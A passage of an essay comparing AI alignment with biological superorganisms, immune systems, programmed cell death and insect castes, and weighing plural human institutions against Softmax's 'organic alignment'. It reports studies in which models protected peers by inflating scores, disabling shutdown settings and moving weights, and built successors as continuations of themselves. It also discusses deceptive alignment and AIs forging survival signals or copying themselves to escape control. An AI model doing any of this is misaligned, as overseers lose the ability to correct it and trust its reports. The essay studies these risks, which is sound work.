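The comparison with kin assumes that we know what counts as one AI. In *The Pando Problem* (2025), Jan Kulveit compares AI systems with Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks in Utah that grow from a single root system. Each trunk can die while the others live, yet by some estimates the grove is the largest organism on Earth.

An individual AI could similarly be one conversation, every conversation that uses the same weights, or a family of models that keeps its name and character through updates. It could also be the character itself. The same weights can produce many characters, and developers could probably train a different model to produce the same character.

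Models with similar training might coordinate without communicating, since each can predict what the others will do. This matters for any safety plan that sets AI systems against one another. Kulveit illustrates the problem by suggesting that you hold a toothpick in each hand and try to make your hands fence. A real fight is hard because each hand has too much information about the other.

The experiments with similarity scores partly support this, but some models defected even against partners described as identical, so similarity does not guarantee coordination. Kulveit recommends checking whether a safety argument still holds if the boundaries between AI systems blur.

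### Bottlenecks and successors

Every copy of a frozen model starts from the same weights, much as every cell in a body descends from one egg. A copy normally loses whatever it picks up during a conversation when the conversation ends. This keeps the copies alike but does not align their interests with people's, because people do not pass through the same bottleneck.

A bottleneck also protects animals by exposing mutant bodies to selection. But a few AI models serve very many users, so there are few alternatives to select from, and a flaw in a model's weights reaches every copy at once.

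The weights that developers use to make the next model are the closest thing AI has to a germ line, and the running copies resemble body cells. In 2001 the biologists Richard Michod and Denis Roze described how traits that reduce conflict among cells can evolve, a process they called *conflict mediation*. They argued that a group of related cells does not become an organism until it has such traits. In *Evolutionary AI Control*, Cadotte (2026) proposes that developers control populations of AI agents that can copy themselves by adapting the ways multicellular organisms control cell reproduction.

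Running copies of a model are already not fully separate from its successors. Developers can train new models on text that earlier ones wrote, so a running copy could influence its successors through its answers. Kulveit's essay includes a story, written by ChatGPT on request, in which an AI does this deliberately. When Hao and Ho gave their retrained models control over a successor, the models tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.

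Shear's plan for each AI to pass on a "seed" of what it has learned would deliberately remove the separation. An AI that had learned to cheat could then pass on its cheating.

### Checking who belongs

Sea squirts can recognise most strangers because their *fuhc* markers are so varied. A company can use a cryptographic signature to prove which model is running, but knowing this is a poor guide to how the model will behave, because the same weights can produce both a helpful character and a deceptive one.

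AI systems may also apply an unintended membership check that people fail. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues had models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The models preferred model-written text more strongly than people did. Each model tested chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77–95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

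Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used 21,828 of these choices to test whether models favour their own writing over that of other models. The estimated extra preference was about 2 percentage points, which could be chance, and the test would probably have detected a preference of 4 points. The models therefore seem to share a taste in writing rather than recognise kin. The five models are now old, but if current ones have the same taste, people who write their own product descriptions could still lose sales.

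Engineers have also copied the immune system directly. Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, designed a way to detect viruses and other changes to stored data:

1. The program divides the data it should protect, called "self", into short strings of equal length.
2. It generates random strings and discards any that match a self string, much as the thymus eliminates T cells that react strongly to the body's own proteins.
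3. It keeps the remaining strings as detectors and repeatedly compares them with the data. A match means that something has changed.

Two strings match if they agree in enough neighbouring positions, usually eight in the tests. In one experiment, 46 detectors caught 84% of random changes to a single string in a set of 128. Each computer can have its own detectors, so a virus that gets past one computer's detectors may still be caught by another's.

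Finding those 46 detectors took almost 35,000 random strings because most of the strings matched self. By Forrest and colleagues' formula, protecting twice as much data with the same matching rule would take about 24 million strings.

The larger problem for AI is that the method needs a "self" that is sound at the start and changes little afterwards. A model may develop bad goals during training, before anyone creates the detectors. And if an AI keeps learning, as Shear wants, the method would flag healthy changes as well as harmful ones.

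### Programs that die by default

The computer scientist Roy Sterritt and colleagues have worked since 2002 on *apoptotic computing*, which borrows from how cells destroy themselves. Sterritt distinguishes between sending a program a command to self-destruct and designing it to stop unless it keeps receiving a "stay alive" signal. He prefers the second approach, because a command may never arrive and an adaptive robot could learn to ignore it. Body cells that depend on survival signals work similarly.

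One proposed use was in swarms of 1,000 small spacecraft that NASA was considering for exploring the asteroid belt. If one craft malfunctioned and could not repair itself, the craft in charge would stop sending it the signal and have another take over its job.

Sterritt acknowledges that dying by default lets an attacker shut down healthy programs by blocking the signal. A capable AI could also forge the signal or copy itself to a computer that does not require one. Lymphoma cells that block apoptosis escape death in a similar way. An AI does not need a kin-selected reason to die if it cannot reach the mechanism, but if it can alter the mechanism, its goals affect whether the safeguard works.

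### Who gets the sanction?

Soybeans can sanction their bacteria because they control the oxygen supply to each nodule. People have similar power over AI systems that depend on them for computers and electricity. A company can withdraw a model that performs badly and put more money into a better one.

As with the bacteria, the penalty can work even if the model does not fear it, because it determines which models have successors. But it favours whatever people can measure, so it also helps models that only appear useful. And people keep this power only as long as AI systems cannot get these resources elsewhere.

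It can also be hard to tell which AI deserves the sanction. When two strains of bacteria share a nodule, peas reduce support to the whole nodule. *How to Count AIs* describes a similar problem for the law, because what looks like one agent may be many instances of several models, and AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge.

Some researchers propose giving AI agents a limited legal identity, so that courts and trading partners have an identifiable party to sanction. This would not require deciding whether an AI is conscious, but it would restrain an AI only if the AI could not abandon one identity and start again under another. Similarly, contracts like those that Tewolde and colleagues tested work only if the AI cannot escape the agreed payments.

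Companies already bring people and AI systems together under common rules. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies multilevel selection to these companies using Price's equation. It divides the change in average performance into four parts: selection between firms, selection among the people in each firm, selection among its AI systems, and interactions between people and AI. The interaction terms need further justification, because Price's equation relates each individual's success to its own traits, and these terms relate a person's success to an AI's traits and an AI's success to a person's.

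Harré expects firms to need rules like those the political economist Elinor Ostrom found in communities that successfully manage shared fisheries and irrigation systems. For example, members monitor one another, and penalties increase with repeated offences. Such rules could stop an AI system from gaining influence at the firm's expense, but they would not necessarily protect the firm's people, because competition between firms favours whatever combination of people and AI is most profitable.

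### When the cheats are faster than the police

Honeybee workers have a much easier job policing each other's eggs than people would have policing AI systems that write code or make deals faster than anyone can check. An egg cannot hide, fight back or learn from earlier inspections. The worker that laid it is no stronger than the workers that eat it, and very few workers lay eggs.

The speed at which a rogue AI copies itself matters because policing can fail abruptly. Suppose the number of rogue copies doubles every day. If defenders then remove 60% of them, the population shrinks by a fifth each day, but if they remove only 40%, it grows by a fifth. If the number grows tenfold each day, defenders have to remove 90% just to stop the growth.

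Animals can survive infections by bacteria and viruses that evolve much faster than they do. During an infection, the immune cells that make antibodies mutate as they multiply, and those whose antibodies bind best to the bacteria or viruses are more likely to survive. This lets the immune cells keep up. The equivalent for people would be using AI systems to police other AI systems. But immune cells have interests in common with the body because they share its genes, and the AI systems doing the policing might not share people's interests.

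Some evidence suggests that the biological safeguards would be unreliable between AI and humans. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues had eight models carry out tasks that could lead to another AI's shutdown, such as grading its work. All eight sometimes protected the other AI without being asked. They inflated its scores, disabled the shutdown setting or moved its weights to another server. They did this more often for an AI that had cooperated with them before.

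*Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026) repeated some of these tests with five models and mostly found the same pattern, although the rates sometimes differed considerably. It also tested four models with a human employee in place of the AI being scored. The employee would lose their job after a low score. The models protected the person about as much as the AI, so the behaviour does not seem to be loyalty to other AI systems. People still cannot rely on an inspector that falsifies its reports to protect human or AI colleagues.

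The replication also found less of this behaviour in the larger models of one family, though the decline was uneven. AI police may also have the opposite fault, since the models Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested rewarded others more readily than they punished them.

### Is an AI that takes over a cancer?

Shear told a critic online that cells have to try to stay aligned and be good at it, and that the body also needs an immune system for when this fails. He expects failures of organic alignment to resemble cancer and failures of hierarchical alignment to resemble a coup. In his view, an AI trying to become a *singleton*, an agent so powerful that nobody else can stop it, has already turned cancerous because its goal is to grow without end.

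The critic replied that the plan then depends on whether defence can keep up with attack. If attacking is much easier than defending, the immune system provides little protection and a false sense of security.

This is a serious objection, because calling an AI cancerous does not help anyone stop it. The immune system has good odds against a new tumour, which starts as one cell among trillions and usually takes years to become dangerous. An AI could start with thousands of copies and spread in hours. Defenders would have advantages too, such as more computers and AI systems of their own, but the biology does not guarantee that these would be enough.

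Shear's definition also misses some takeovers. An AI could seize control and then stop growing, making it a singleton without the trait he considers cancerous. Central control is also not always a sign of disease. When the complex cell evolved, many genes from the bacterium that became the mitochondrion moved into the host's DNA, and the partnership has lasted for more than a billion years.

### The argument that superintelligence is cancer

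Another argument is that superintelligence resembles cancer. In this thought experiment, a community of bacteria hears about a "super-cell" with no limits on its growth. Such a cell seems bound to outcompete the others and take over, but super-cells do not fill the world. Ordinary cells joined into bodies that can suppress runaway growth, and humans, each made of trillions of cells, reached the moon, which no giant cell could have done. On this view, people should get better at working together instead of building a superintelligence they cannot control.

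The example illustrates how a well-organised group can achieve more than a single powerful member, but it gives much less reason to think that people would survive a superintelligence. Cancers often die only because they kill the body they depend on. Animals evolved their defences over hundreds of millions of years, because those that died young of cancer left fewer descendants. Humanity has only one civilisation, so it cannot improve its defences in this way.

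A tumour also has no foresight and needs the body's blood supply. A superintelligence could plan ahead, hide its intentions and perhaps eventually run its own power stations and factories.

The argument also wrongly equates ability with uncontrolled growth. A cell becomes cancerous by escaping the limits on its division, which does not make it more intelligent. The brain does most of a person's planning, yet its mature nerve cells almost never divide.

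## What would become of the humans in such a whole?

People could be worse off in a combined whole of humans and AI even if its safeguards worked, because biological wholes protect their parts only as far as those parts are useful to the whole. Cells and worker bees also lost the ability to live and breed independently. Members of human societies have mostly kept this ability, and many also have legal rights against their society.

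### The point of no return

For Boomsma and Gawne, permanent physical castes mark a point of no return, which insect lineages reach in three steps:

1. Some individuals specialise in founding nests and breeding.
2. Some of their offspring develop into helpers with permanently reduced fertility, such as the soldiers of certain termites.
3. All the remaining helpers lose the ability to mate, so no member can do everything that reproduction requires.

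A helper has alternatives until the last step. In *Polistes* paper wasps, a subordinate female can take over the nest if the dominant breeder dies. David Queller and Joan Strassmann wrote in 1991 that if a *Polistes* colony is an organism, it is a peculiar one whose parts are "each vying to become a gonad".

Once the castes are permanent, selection can reshape queens and workers for their separate tasks. Boomsma and Gawne know of no lineage that has returned to independence. Some ants, including the clonal raider ant, have lost their queens, and their workers reproduce. But these ants still live only in colonies, and Boomsma and Gawne treat such cases as the loss of a caste rather than a return to independence.

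The breeders lose their independence too. A honeybee queen cannot start a nest without a swarm of workers, and the higher termites keep their breeders in a closed royal cell. Boomsma and Gawne describe such breeders as domesticated by the workers. They conclude that these colonies are "no longer societies", because no member can act fully independently.

Boomsma and Gawne also deny that a lineage must suppress its conflicts before passing this point. Workers that cannot mate no longer compete to become the main breeder, so losing that option itself removes much of the conflict. A lack of conflict within a superorganism is therefore poor evidence that its members are doing well.

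Humans and AI would be partners of different kinds, more like a cell and its mitochondria than a family of bees. According to Bourke's summary, Boomsma's later work places the point of no return for mitochondria at the stage when the host completely enclosed them and they could reproduce only with it. The equivalent for people would be a world in which they could have children only through systems that AI controlled.

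Softmax does not propose this. Its mission statement says that the "we" of a body's cells becomes an "I", but it also gives families, guilds and nations as examples of organic alignment. People can usually leave a guild or a nation, but a liver cell cannot survive for long outside the body. What humans would give up depends on which of these the whole came to resemble.

### Are human societies superorganisms?

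The case for calling some human groups superorganisms rests on how well they coordinate. In 1989, David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober defined a superorganism as a collection of creatures that together have the functional organisation of an organism, a definition that does not require castes.

In 1994 Wilson and Sober applied the idea to the Hutterites, a Christian group in North America whose colonies own property in common. When a colony grows too large, its members divide themselves into two lists, balanced for age, sex and skills. Everyone packs, and a lottery decides which half leaves. Nobody can gain by putting the best workers on one list, because nobody knows in advance which list will leave. Wilson and Sober compared this to the fair cell division that produces eggs and sperm.

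Nowak and colleagues went further and described humans as eusocial. Boomsma and Gawne trace the support for this claim to a suggestion that menopause is a form of altruism, since older women stop having children and can help raise other people's. They reply that menopause does not divide women into breeders and helpers, because all women go through it. Humans also did not evolve from ancestors with strict lifelong monogamy, as insects with permanent castes did.

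The geneticist Ronald Fisher pointed out in 1930 that an insect society is more like an animal's body than like a human society, because both the colony and the body confine reproduction to specialised members. In the same year the biologist Julian Huxley complained that nearly all the morals that people had drawn from insect societies were false.

The term "superorganism" reasonably describes how a Hutterite colony organises its work, but it is misleading about what the members have given up. Hutterites marry, have children and sometimes leave. Even a nun, who gives up having children, can leave her order and start a family.

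Leaving can still be very expensive, and a right to leave protects people only if they can afford to use it. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that men expelled from a Hutterite colony in Manitoba had no right to a share of its property, although they had worked there for years.

### Useful parts or parasites?

When Softmax announced its plans in 2025, a researcher it had funded welcomed them in the essay *Alignment first, intelligence later*. The researcher, who was not writing on the company's behalf, argues that AI should align with "the pursuit of building ever-larger superorganisms" as well as with "narrow human preferences".

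A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI, raised the worry that organically aligned AIs might start to see humans as parasites instead of useful parts of the whole. The commenter had found nothing by Softmax that mentioned this risk.

The AI in this scenario might be completely loyal to the whole, unlike a cancerous AI, which would harm it. If AI systems did nearly all the useful work, humans would use land and energy and contribute little in return. Removing them could then look like good maintenance. Honeybee workers similarly expel drones at the end of the mating season, although the drones have not cheated.

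Human societies have also punished people they judged not to contribute. In 1961 Soviet Russia adopted a decree against "parasites", people it accused of avoiding socially useful work. In 1964 a Leningrad court sentenced the poet Joseph Brodsky to five years of exile and labour under this policy. The judge asked who had recognised him as a poet. Brodsky won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1987, so the court had misjudged his contribution.

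The objection is strongest against an AI that values people because they are useful to the whole. A family keeps caring for a member who can no longer work, and Shear hopes AI will care about people in a similar way. But the mission statement makes the group's flourishing the shared goal, and a group can sometimes flourish by getting rid of members.

### Stalin and Mao

The same commenter pointed out that organic alignment among people can fail catastrophically and produce someone like Stalin or Mao. The usual explanation is that power corrupts, but the commenter suggested that these rulers could also be cases of *deceptive alignment*, in which an agent appears to share a group's goals until it is strong enough to pursue its own.

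Under both explanations, good behaviour among equals is weak evidence about how a very powerful AI would treat people, which is a problem for Softmax's training plan. If power corrupts, an agent that cooperates sincerely in small groups of equals may change once it is much stronger than its partners. If the agent was deceiving its partners all along, it would still have behaved well in those groups.

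Stalin and Mao are awkward examples for Shear's argument that people eventually stop obeying a mad king, because both held power until they died. Mao remained China's leader even after his policies largely caused the famine of 1959–61, which killed tens of millions of people.

Doane, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such rulers destroyed the structures that let people object to decisions and block them. Doane is criticising the idea that obedience is enough, because an AI that perfectly obeyed a tyrant would make the tyrant stronger. So this history is a reason to limit how much power any person or AI can hold, rather than a reason to favour hierarchical alignment over organic alignment.

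### Who decides what is good for the whole?

In reply to another critic in the same discussion, Shear described an AI that sees itself as part of human civilisation and cares about the survival of the whole "and of its parts including itself". Such an AI would have less reason to seize power or treat people as outsiders.

The answer leaves open what the AI should do when the whole and its parts need different things. Stalin and Mao also claimed to act for a larger whole. A person can sincerely identify with a nation and still sacrifice many of the people in it.

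Nobody has to decide what health means for an animal's body, because natural selection has shaped the signals that its cells follow. Selection has produced no such standard for a union of humans and AI, so someone would have to choose one. For example, if a civilisation could double its scientific knowledge by letting its human population fall by half, we could not use biology to determine whether that would make it healthier.

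In *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, Levin doubts that there is one set of human values to use as the standard. Societies disagree about what makes a good life, and some cultures explicitly reject individual agency, free thought and even physical safety as values. He writes that "aligning toward human flourishing" is therefore poorly defined. This is a problem for his collaborators at Softmax, who have made flourishing their goal.

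Levin argues that anyone who aligns an AI has to choose some values and should state them openly, knowing that many people will find the result disappointing or even harmful. He does not claim that all values are equally good. Training agents to care about a whole still requires choosing values, because somebody has to define the whole and what counts as its flourishing.

He also thinks that a system's real motivations may have little to do with what its designers intended. He cites a 2024 study he wrote with Taining Zhang and Softmax's co-founder Adam Goldstein about simple sorting programs. Each number in a list moved itself into place using one of several methods. Numbers using the same method tended to cluster for a while, although the programs contained no instruction to do this.

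The sorting study is weak evidence for motivation, since a pattern can appear without anything wanting it. But Levin also warns, independently of that study, that language models' words may give a false impression of an inner observer whose preferences match what they write. If so, an AI saying it feels part of human civilisation would not be enough to show that it does.

People might also change to suit the AI. Levin points out that when we try to change our friends, spouses or children, we often change too. He asks how far we should let AI change us, and does not think humanity has a good answer. If AI systems gradually persuaded people to want whatever suited the whole, everyone might end up aligned without the AI moving towards human values at all.

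### What protects people who are no longer needed?

In biology, a part that is no longer useful has little protection. Worker bees drag ageing drones out of the hive even though the drones are their kin.

Being useful has often given people power. Freestone argues in *The perennial alignment problem* that people need control over their rulers, not just alignment with them. One of his examples comes from Aristotle, who noted that the ordinary men who rowed Athens' warships had become indispensable. Aristotle thought their victories at sea had strengthened the city's democracy.

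In a related argument, Jan Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governments respond to citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so AI that replaced people in these roles would also weaken citizens' influence. Horses had no influence apart from the need for their labor. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 but only about 3 million in 1960, after tractors and cars had replaced most of them.

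Unlike horses, people can make rules that protect those who do not contribute. Most rich countries pay pensions and support people who are too ill to work. Voters support this partly out of self-interest, because most expect to grow old and any of them could become ill. An AI would not expect to grow old or ill, so the protection would have to come from its concern for people or from an institution it could not override.

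### Living together without merging

Rights, courts and the freedom to leave can limit conflict among people who never share a goal. A court can make cheating unprofitable without making anyone less selfish, as policing does in Frank's model. Rights also limit what a majority may take from one person, a protection that cells in a body do not have. Krier's preference for a liberal democracy with competing values is consistent with this approach.

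The freedom to leave can help even the people who stay. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1970 that members of a failing organisation can complain or leave, and that leaders take complaints more seriously when leaving is a real possibility.

There is evidence that such institutions prevent some disasters. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine had occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. India had none after independence, while China had one under Mao. Critics and newspapers could embarrass an Indian government into acting, but Chinese officials hid the shortages.

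These institutions did much less against ordinary poverty, because the right to object is little help to people whose suffering attracts no attention. Sen and Jean Drèze calculated that India's everyday death rate, which was higher than China's, led to more extra deaths about every eight years than China's famine had.

A plural order would not need everyone to agree on one definition of flourishing, so it fits Levin's doubts better than a single shared goal does. It could also include AI systems, which might own property or make contracts under the same laws as people. But separate groups that compete freely can harm everyone, such as by overfishing or racing to build weapons, so they need some common rules and someone strong enough to enforce them.

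Enforcement is the weak point when one side is much more capable. Freestone describes how early humans learned to throw rocks, so several weaker people could kill a stronger one from a distance. On this account, people could control their leaders because no leader was stronger than everyone else together. If an AI became stronger than all people together, their rights would depend on its goodwill, which Shear's proposal also relies on.

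The freedom to leave would be just as fragile. It would be worth little if the same AI systems ran every country's farms, hospitals and banks. People would need to keep some farms, hospitals and banks working without AI, even at a higher cost, and agree on the rules while AI systems still depend on people.

*On Reverse Alignment* (Scully, 2026) describes a coalition of 27 experts who want to redesign institutions so that people can steer superintelligent AI instead of being subjugated by it. They start from the premise that new technologies deliver their promised benefits only after institutions adapt. The project is more a research programme than a finished design, and Scully invites readers to propose what the new institutions should be.

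Softmax's vision overlaps with a plural order, since Shear also wants many separate AIs that restrain one another. They differ mainly when a person and the whole want different things. In a plural order, that person can go to court or leave, even if everyone else thinks the whole would be healthier without them.
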